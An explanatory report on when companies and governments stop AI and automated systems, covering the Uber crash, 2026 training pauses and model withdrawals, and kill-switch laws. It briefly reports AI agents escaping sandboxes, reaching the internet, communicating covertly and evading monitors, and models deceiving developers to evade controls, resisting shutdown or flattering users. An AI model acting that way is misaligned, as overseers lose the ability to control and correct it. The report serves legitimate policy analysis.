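On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

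The car then held back its brakes for one second, as Uber had designed it to do whenever avoiding a crash required hard braking. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, though no alert told her to. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to reduce the speed of impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator began to steer away, 0.02 seconds before impact.

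The car also had an emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

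The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB found that her failure to watch the road was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to it. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Each car had carried two operators until the previous autumn. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, still used two.

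Uber's decision to use one operator per car is the clearest sign of commercial pressure. Uber told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the work simple enough for one person. Uber's passenger rides in the test cars were free and ended in November 2017, so the company gained faster development rather than fares.

A commercial motive is harder to establish for the brakes. False alarms are dangerous in traffic because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the NTSB doesn't say that false alarms caused them. The conflict with Volvo's system was also real. But by the time Uber resumed testing, nine months after the crash, its engineers had changed their radars' frequency, worked out with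 Volvo which system should have priority, and removed the one-second pause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though the top speed was now 25 mph instead of 45.

Uber could therefore have solved at least the technical conflict earlier if it had prioritized it. The NTSB's findings don't show whether Uber delayed because it was in a hurry or because it trusted the operator to brake. The design relied heavily on her, and Uber then removed her colleague without checking closely that she was watching the road.

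### The business case for stopping

The calculations so far leave out much of what an operator loses when it fails to stop. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and a regulator may close the business down. If 40 of the software company's 500 customers left after a fraud it could have prevented, and it lost a year's fees from each, it would lose $4 million on top of its $1 million share of the theft. Its threshold for a $200,000 stop would drop from 20 to 4 per cent.

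Both companies above suffered serious consequences. Knight ran short of the capital it was required to hold, and within a year its parent merged with another trading firm. The $12 million Knight paid to settle the charges (SEC, 2013) was small by comparison. Uber halted its road tests in every city, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. It closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

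This incentive depends on customers finding out that the company could have stopped the fraud. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that they would, the expected loss of fees falls to $2 million and the threshold rises to about 7 per cent. Knight's trades and Uber's crash were publicly visible, but a fraud spread thinly over 500 wholesalers' accounts would be easier to miss, or to blame on the wholesalers.

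Vendors present kill switches as a way to adopt AI faster. In Cybernews, George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, calls security "the accelerant and the safety net" for new technology. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses invest more readily when they understand the security requirements. Buyers care about control. In Okta's *Survey* of companies buying AI agents, 83 per cent named data leaks as a concern and 80 per cent named agents with too much access.

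That is a good reason to buy a kill switch, but a weaker reason to use it. A switch can reassure customers for years even if nobody presses or tests it. ITPro reports a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down a running agent, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. And if a business gives agents more important work because it has a switch, each stop will cost more, so the business will need a stronger reason to use it.

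Raj Rajamani, the head of JetStream Security, says in Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* that companies hold back on AI partly because they can't stop one system without disrupting others. He sells a product that claims to solve this, but this is the most convincing part of the sales pitch because the arithmetic supports it. Suppose only one wholesaler's agent has gone wrong and could lose $20,000. If stopping it meant stopping all 500 agents, at a cost of $200,000, even an operator that bore all the harm would let it run. Stopping just that agent costs $400, which brings the threshold for stopping it back to a 2 per cent chance of the loss.

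Operators can also make intervention less disruptive by blocking the harmful action and letting the agent continue its other work. ETN, a Finnish electronics magazine, reports that the security company Check Point favours this for agents that overreach while trying to finish a task, and would reserve immediate stops for agents that an attacker has hijacked. Check Point warns that users will look for ways around controls that interrupt too readily. In its own experiments, offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as simply blocking the dangerous action, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as with no controls. Those were laboratory tests, and nobody has shown that a commercial product does as well.

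## Have AI companies stopped when stopping was expensive?

The companies that train the most capable models face the same choice as the operator of the 500 invoice agents, with far more money at stake. They can stop at four points, which differ widely in cost.

Pausing training delays the next model but doesn't interrupt service to current customers. Pausing tests costs less at first, though it may delay the model's release. Withholding a release gives up income the company isn't yet earning. Withdrawing a product cuts off people who already use it and may have built their work around it, so it is the closest of these to switching off a working agent. A company that readily pauses training might still be slow to withdraw a product.

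### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it couldn't keep below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

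Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic argued that the world would be less safe if one laboratory stopped while its rivals kept going. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

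The argument has some force, because if a careful company pauses for six months and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may end up with the most capable model. But every company in the race can make the same argument. If two developers are level and each has a policy of pausing only when it is well ahead, neither will pause, however alarming the evidence, even if each would gladly pause if the other did. The condition also makes the promise weakest when competition is closest, which is when the pressure to carry on is strongest. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the condition has been met, because the company itself judges how far ahead it is.

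OpenAI's main promise is in its Preparedness Framework, which ties the safeguards a model needs to its capabilities. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown security holes in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI then has to strengthen its safeguards during development as well as before release.

These promises mostly concern models that a company has yet to finish or release. Perez found that no leading developer's framework provides for halting a model that is already running. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinated checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposals the same day. Perez points out that these proposals also concern the pace of development and don't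 address how to stop a system in operation.

### OpenAI pauses its training

After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

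On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI publicly described the two-week pause. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued, so the pause took nothing away from existing customers.

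OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). That claim is fair for Astra, which took no part in the breach and whose own test results raised concerns. The two-week pause is harder to separate from the breach, because OpenAI says it used the time to harden its training systems after the incident.

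OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) both that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. Still, it slowed down as its own written policy required, at some cost to itself, while its rivals were free to carry on.

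The second pause began about three weeks after that restart. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which implies it began on 20 September.

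OpenAI spent part of the pause testing its own repairs by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses before restarting. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether they could exploit one with some effort.

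This restart was much better than the one in July, when evaluations resumed within two days and agents were soon back on the internet. But no outsider has published a check of the September repairs. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found in its monitoring during an earlier review.

Together, the two pauses delayed some of OpenAI's most important training by about 25 days. That is a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but a far smaller one than the open-ended halt the Seoul commitments describe.

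### Anthropic pauses its tests

When Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, it said it had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing infrastructure (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and in-house tests more briefly.

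Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also suspended, for several weeks, the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for its unreleased models. By 31 August most of this training had resumed with a new classifier monitoring it. Anthropic was still keeping some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them by hand, and others until it had an updated classifier.

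Reuters reported that the external tests had restarted by then, but Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic's post gave no date for lifting the pause.

Anthropic did not say how much any of this cost. The closest figure it gave is for a wider effort that began in early April, when it moved about 150 product engineers and other staff to security, reliability and privacy, which took priority over other work where necessary. If those engineers all stayed until the end of August, they spent about 62 person-years on this work. That is a lot of time taken from building products, although better reliability and privacy also help to sell them.

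The timing of Anthropic's disclosure matters more than the cost of its pause. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI described its own pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, since Anthropic suspended particular environments and OpenAI suspended whole runs. But anyone relying on public statements in mid-August would have concluded that only OpenAI had paused any training.

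### Releases held back

In April Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at hacking. The company gave the model to 12 large American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so they could find and fix holes in their own systems. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards. Anthropic temporarily gave up sales to the mass market but kept some of its most valuable customers.

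OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. It started previewing the model with a small group of vetted partners on 26 June and released it widely on 9 July. OpenAI publicly objected that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). Later in the year, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Meta delayed its Muse model.

Withholding a release doesn't force customers to move their work to another supplier, because nobody is using the model yet. The sacrifice is also hard to measure. OpenAI had set no launch date for the original Astra when it announced in August that it was slowing down, so outsiders can't calculate how long the safety work delayed the model. A developer may also describe a delay as caution when the model is late because it is unfinished or disappointing.

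### Ninety minutes to withdraw Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were already in use when they were withdrawn on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, and Anthropic did not choose the withdrawal. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests.

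Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way round those classifiers. Their prompts led Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

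Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national security threat. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models voluntarily within 24 hours.

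The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the directive and nine hours after the call that Anthropic's source described.

Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Nationality mattered because, under the "deemed export" standard in US export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The ban therefore covered customers abroad, foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

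In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company disputed both the evidence and the process. It said that:

- the government had described only one narrow way round the safeguards, and only verbally;
- the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day;
- other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities;
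- nobody had shown that a worrying bypass had led to harm; and
- the same standard, applied across the industry, would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic's technical argument seems fairly strong. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with its contents. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and said all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration, though the company had an obvious interest in the result of its own tests.

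A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. The newsletter writer thezvi, a critic of the order, argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no jailbreak, but also thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable down.

If the official's account is right, Anthropic had a chance to withdraw a product in use and declined. It had strong commercial reasons to do so. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, and Fable 5 had been on sale for three days. But it also thought the warning was wrong, so we can't tell from this episode what it would have done about a warning it believed.

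### What customers lost, and how the models came back

Axios reported that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with rivals' models, including cheaper Chinese ones. For an agent in the middle of a job, losing the model was a category 0 stop, made by someone who couldn't see what the agent was doing. A well-prepared operator could have switched to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

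The loss of Mythos 5 did a different kind of harm, because its users were trying to find security holes before attackers did. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Switching off the model took away a defensive tool as well as a possible weapon.

Nobody has published what the withdrawal cost Anthropic in sales. The immediate loss may have been smaller than it looks, because several subscription plans included Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June. Losing customers permanently to a rival would cost the company more.

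The models returned in stages:

1. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted US organisations.
2. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
3. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible.

Before redeploying Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so paying customers got back a somewhat less convenient product.

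According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. It separately offered officials computing power for their research and earlier access to its most capable models.

Perez admires the return, which was gradual and depended on evidence, more than the order itself. He notes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how a stopped system may start again. The evidence in this case settled less than it might have, though. If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same thing, the new classifier removed an ability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

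### Withdrawals that nobody ordered

AI companies have also withdrawn products voluntarily, as Microsoft did with Tay. Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to create pictures of people in February 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

Both of the later stops cost the companies much less than the loss of Fable 5. Google kept the rest of Gemini running, and OpenAI restored the previous version, so most customers could carry on as before. These stops are evidence that a company will act quickly when it has a replacement for the product. It is much harder for a company to withdraw its best model for weeks while rivals are ready to serve its customers.

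Anthropic made a more selective stop some weeks before the June order. The government asked it to cut off one global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. No formal order has been reported, but the request came from outside, and granting it cost little because it affected only one customer.

OpenAI has since accepted frequent small stops from the monitors that check how customers use Astra. In ChatGPT and Codex, it may ask users to review a flagged action before the task continues, while flagged tasks in other companies' software simply stop. OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Some of those customers will be annoyed enough to try a rival, so OpenAI is risking revenue by choosing to make these stops.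 It says it plans to adjust the monitors to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It could do this by improving detection or merely by raising the threshold for flagging an action, and customers would see fewer interruptions either way.

### The stops that outsiders never see

The main stops of 2026 for which dates or durations are public compare as follows:

| Kind of stop | What stopped | How long | Who decided | What ended it |
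|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | 2 weeks; the largest run stayed on hold until 28 August | OpenAI | New security requirements |
| Training | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on frontier models, and their internal use | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI | Simulated attacks and repairs |
| Training | Anthropic's higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still closed on 31 August | Anthropic | A new classifier or a manual review |
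| Tests | Anthropic's external cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Several weeks | Anthropic | New safeguards |
| Release | General access to GPT-5.6 | About 2 weeks after the preview began | OpenAI, at the US government's request | Wide release on 9 July |
| Product in use | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 14 days for the first Mythos users, 19 for Fable | US government | New safeguards and government approval |

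When the companies stopped voluntarily, existing customers kept their service. This could be because companies stop only when it doesn't hurt sales, or because the danger lay mainly in training and testing. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, it had no need to withdraw a product. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

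The companies also wrote most of this record themselves, and outsiders rarely learn about a stop that a company considered and rejected. A developer that announced ten pauses could have paused 83 per cent of the times it considered doing so (10 of 12) or only 10 per cent (10 of 100).

Two refusals to stop have become public. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, and according to the official, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 before the order. Stopping the ExploitGym run would have cost very little, so a refusal to stop isn't always a sign of commercial pressure.

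Public attention probably made some of the stops easier. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its servers before OpenAI knew who was responsible, and a developer that had carried on as normal would have faced fierce criticism. OpenAI might have been slower to pause over a problem that only its own staff knew about. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives one small counterexample. Published the day before the company disclosed its part in the attack, it says OpenAI had paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. Nobody outside the company had been pressing for that pause, although the model was in limited use and pausing it did not risk losing customers.

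Axios noted in August that both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A planned share sale makes lost income more damaging, since investors will examine the latest sales figures. It also makes a reputation for caution more valuable, because another break-in could scare investors away. A short, well-publicised training pause makes a company look responsible without reducing sales. Withdrawing a popular model would reduce sales just as investors were valuing the company.

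## What do laws require, and who may order a stop?

The US government used an export-control order to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had no law designed for stopping AI systems, and it still has none. A few other governments have such laws, and lawmakers in Congress and California have proposed more. Some of these laws and bills require a company to build the means to stop its system, and some let an official order a stop. Many others only require a company to publish its safety plans, report incidents or submit to audits, all of which it could do without a working kill switch.

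### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring staff, scoring credit and running critical infrastructure. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The company that supplies the system (the "provider") must build this in and describe it in the instructions. The organisation that uses the system (the "deployer") chooses who oversees it.

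Suppose a retailer uses an agent to screen job applicants. Someone on its staff must be able to stop the agent, but no public authority may order that person to do so, as Perez points out.

Article 26(5) requires the retailer itself to monitor the agent against the provider's instructions. If the retailer has reason to think that the agent may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must suspend use and inform the national authority and either the provider or the distributor. The article makes no exception for an expensive stop. But the retailer decides whether it has such a reason, relying on instructions that the provider wrote. A retailer that wants to keep using the agent can therefore be slow to conclude that it must suspend it.

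National authorities control whether a system may be on the market. If an authority finds that a system is risky and breaks the rules, it gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, and steps in itself if the company does too little. The Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use, so authorities can use this power to stop a running agent, but the process is slow. If the company has the full three weeks to act, an agent that acts every two seconds can take about 900,000 actions in that time.

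The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duty to act can fall on a company that is poorly placed to carry it out. A reseller that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider. The company that trained the model and still runs it must then cooperate with the reseller and give it some technical access, but the Act imposes those duties to help certify the system, not to stop it.

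None of these articles requires a stop drill or sets conditions for restarting an agent that a deployer has suspended. The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even then, the wholesaler's invoice agent will probably fall outside Article 14, because the Act doesn't treat paying suppliers as a high-risk use.

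### Korea, China and Vietnam

Three Asian countries also have binding rules on stopping AI. The table summarises the provisions that Perez reproduces.

| Law | Who may stop what | On what evidence | Testing and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may tell a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Neither |
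| Korea, Framework Act on AI (in force January 2026) | The science minister may order a company to end or correct a violation | An investigation that finds a breach of the Act | Neither |
| China, measures on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop producing and sending illegal content; regulators may suspend the service | Illegal content; for regulators, a refusal to make corrections, or serious circumstances | Providers must correct the fault, for example by retraining the model |
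| China, measures on human-like AI (in force July 2026) | Providers must limit or stop the service; regulators may order it to stop | A major security threat; for regulators, as above | Neither, but providers must keep the records |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (in force March 2026) | Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system; authorities may require a suspension or recall | A serious incident | Authorities may require a reassessment |

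Korea's older act comes closest to what most people imagine an official kill switch to be. A company that receives a shutdown request must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency may ask a company to use a switch that the company was never required to install. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no agency is in charge of it. The power would not cover the invoice fraud, which put nobody's life or body in danger.

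Korea's newer act requires companies to manage risks and assign people to oversee high-impact AI. It mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research into making it work.

China's rules mainly control information. The 2023 measures deal with illegal content, and the 2026 measures with services that interact with users in a human-like way. Neither is well suited to an agent that empties a bank account without producing illegal content. The 2026 measures cap fines at 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), even when a service has harmed someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to stop the service would matter far more than the fine.

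Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national one. It gives the company a duty and the state a separate power that it can use before the company fails. The authorities can also suspend a system that was already running when the law took effect if they judge that it risks causing serious harm. Elsewhere, officials usually have to wait for a breach or an incident. But the power to suspend these existing systems lasts only for a transitional period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

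### What American law already requires

Perez found no American AI law that provides a way to stop a running system. An executive order of June 2026 directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

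California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient of the report power to stop the model or ensures that they would know how to.

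Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which users talk to for company or support. These laws require operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none requires operators to end the conversation. The PAUSE Act, a California bill that did not pass, would have silenced the chatbot after a second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours, until a person had reviewed the exchange.

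The nearest thing to a stop in American AI law is a California rule about labelling AI output. If a customer modifies a licensed generative AI system so that it can no longer include a required disclosure in its output, the state's AI Transparency Act requires the company that licensed it to revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must then stop using the system, and if they don't, the state's attorney general can ask a court to order them to. California has no comparable procedure for an agent that breaks into another company's servers.

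President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It recommends that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. It does not mention halting a system. The accord is voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged the industry's "self-policing". An auditor could ask to see the results of a stop drill, but the company would not have to hold one.

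### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is a House bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would be the first American law to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The bill would apply to companies that operated such a system, offered it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

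The wholesaler is far too small to qualify, but it would lose its model if the government ordered the developer to stop. The revenue test could also exempt the newest models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so if the test applied to each model separately, the bill would not have covered it in June 2026. The sponsors presumably mean a company's income from all its large models, but the text could be clearer.

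Each covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk; and
- shut the system down.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, lists the ability to throttle a system as well as shut it down. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists switching off individual capabilities. The bill itself only requires Homeland Security to consider mandating such intermediate measures, along with moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

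Homeland Security could issue an emergency order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
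4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The fourth trigger is very broad. An invoice agent that tries to pay a fraudster after reading a false email is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Nobody would expect the government to shut down a model over £18,000, and the bill requires any order to be proportionate, but Homeland Security would have wide discretion to decide what meets the trigger.

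The House bill also makes a large exception for incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so it might be exempt. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but OpenAI could answer that the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". California's SB 53 has a narrower exception for deceptive models, which covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deception. The House bill could sensibly adopt similar wording, since the best-documented escapes of 2026 all began in tests.

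Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's data. That check is valuable, given that OpenAI believed it had shut down a family of models in July and found another version still running six days later.

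A company would have 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider the order, which would stay in force while the department reconsidered it. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

Disobeying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Even the higher penalty might be less than a very large developer would lose by stopping, since a year of disobedience would cost $7.3 billion and the affected system might earn more than that. The developer would still have other reasons to obey, because the government could ask a court to compel it and few companies would want to be known for refusing. But a penalty tied to revenue, like the European one, would rise as companies grew.

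The bill does not require stop drills, set a time limit on an order, or specify what a company must show before it restarts. Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these could appear three months after the deadline for the binding rules.

By early October the bill was with a House subcommittee and had one cosponsor. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

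### Other proposals in Congress and California

Several other proposals would give officials a power to stop AI:

- **A Senate draft.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws.
- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced this in September. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill is in committee.
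- **The SAFE AI Act.** Three members of the House published an outline on 19 November. It combines compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports with an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".
- **California's recommendations.** On 18 November the state recommended a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and verified plans for containing risks. The governor-elect has said he will work with the legislature on them from January.

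Bureau of AI's risk-management blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes the last two and argues that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement. An official would have to decide under pressure what evidence was enough. The objection is fair, but a precise trigger can apply too late. An agent heading for $100 million in damage would not meet the Kill Switch Act's damage trigger until the damage was done, which is probably why the bill adds the vaguer triggers.

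California has also recently enacted two laws on auditing, one creating independent verification organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. These laws could eventually supply people qualified to test a kill switch, but the shutdown power is still only a recommendation.

The table separates the ability to stop a system from the power to order a stop and from duties to report or undergo audits.

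| Measure | Must the company be able to stop the system? | Can an official order a stop? | Reports or audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes, through withdrawal or recall | Reports of serious incidents | High-risk duties postponed |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | Reports of critical incidents | Enacted; RAISE takes effect in January |
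| White House accord | No | No | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, in four ways | Yes, Homeland Security | Report within 15 days; audit after an order | Not enacted |
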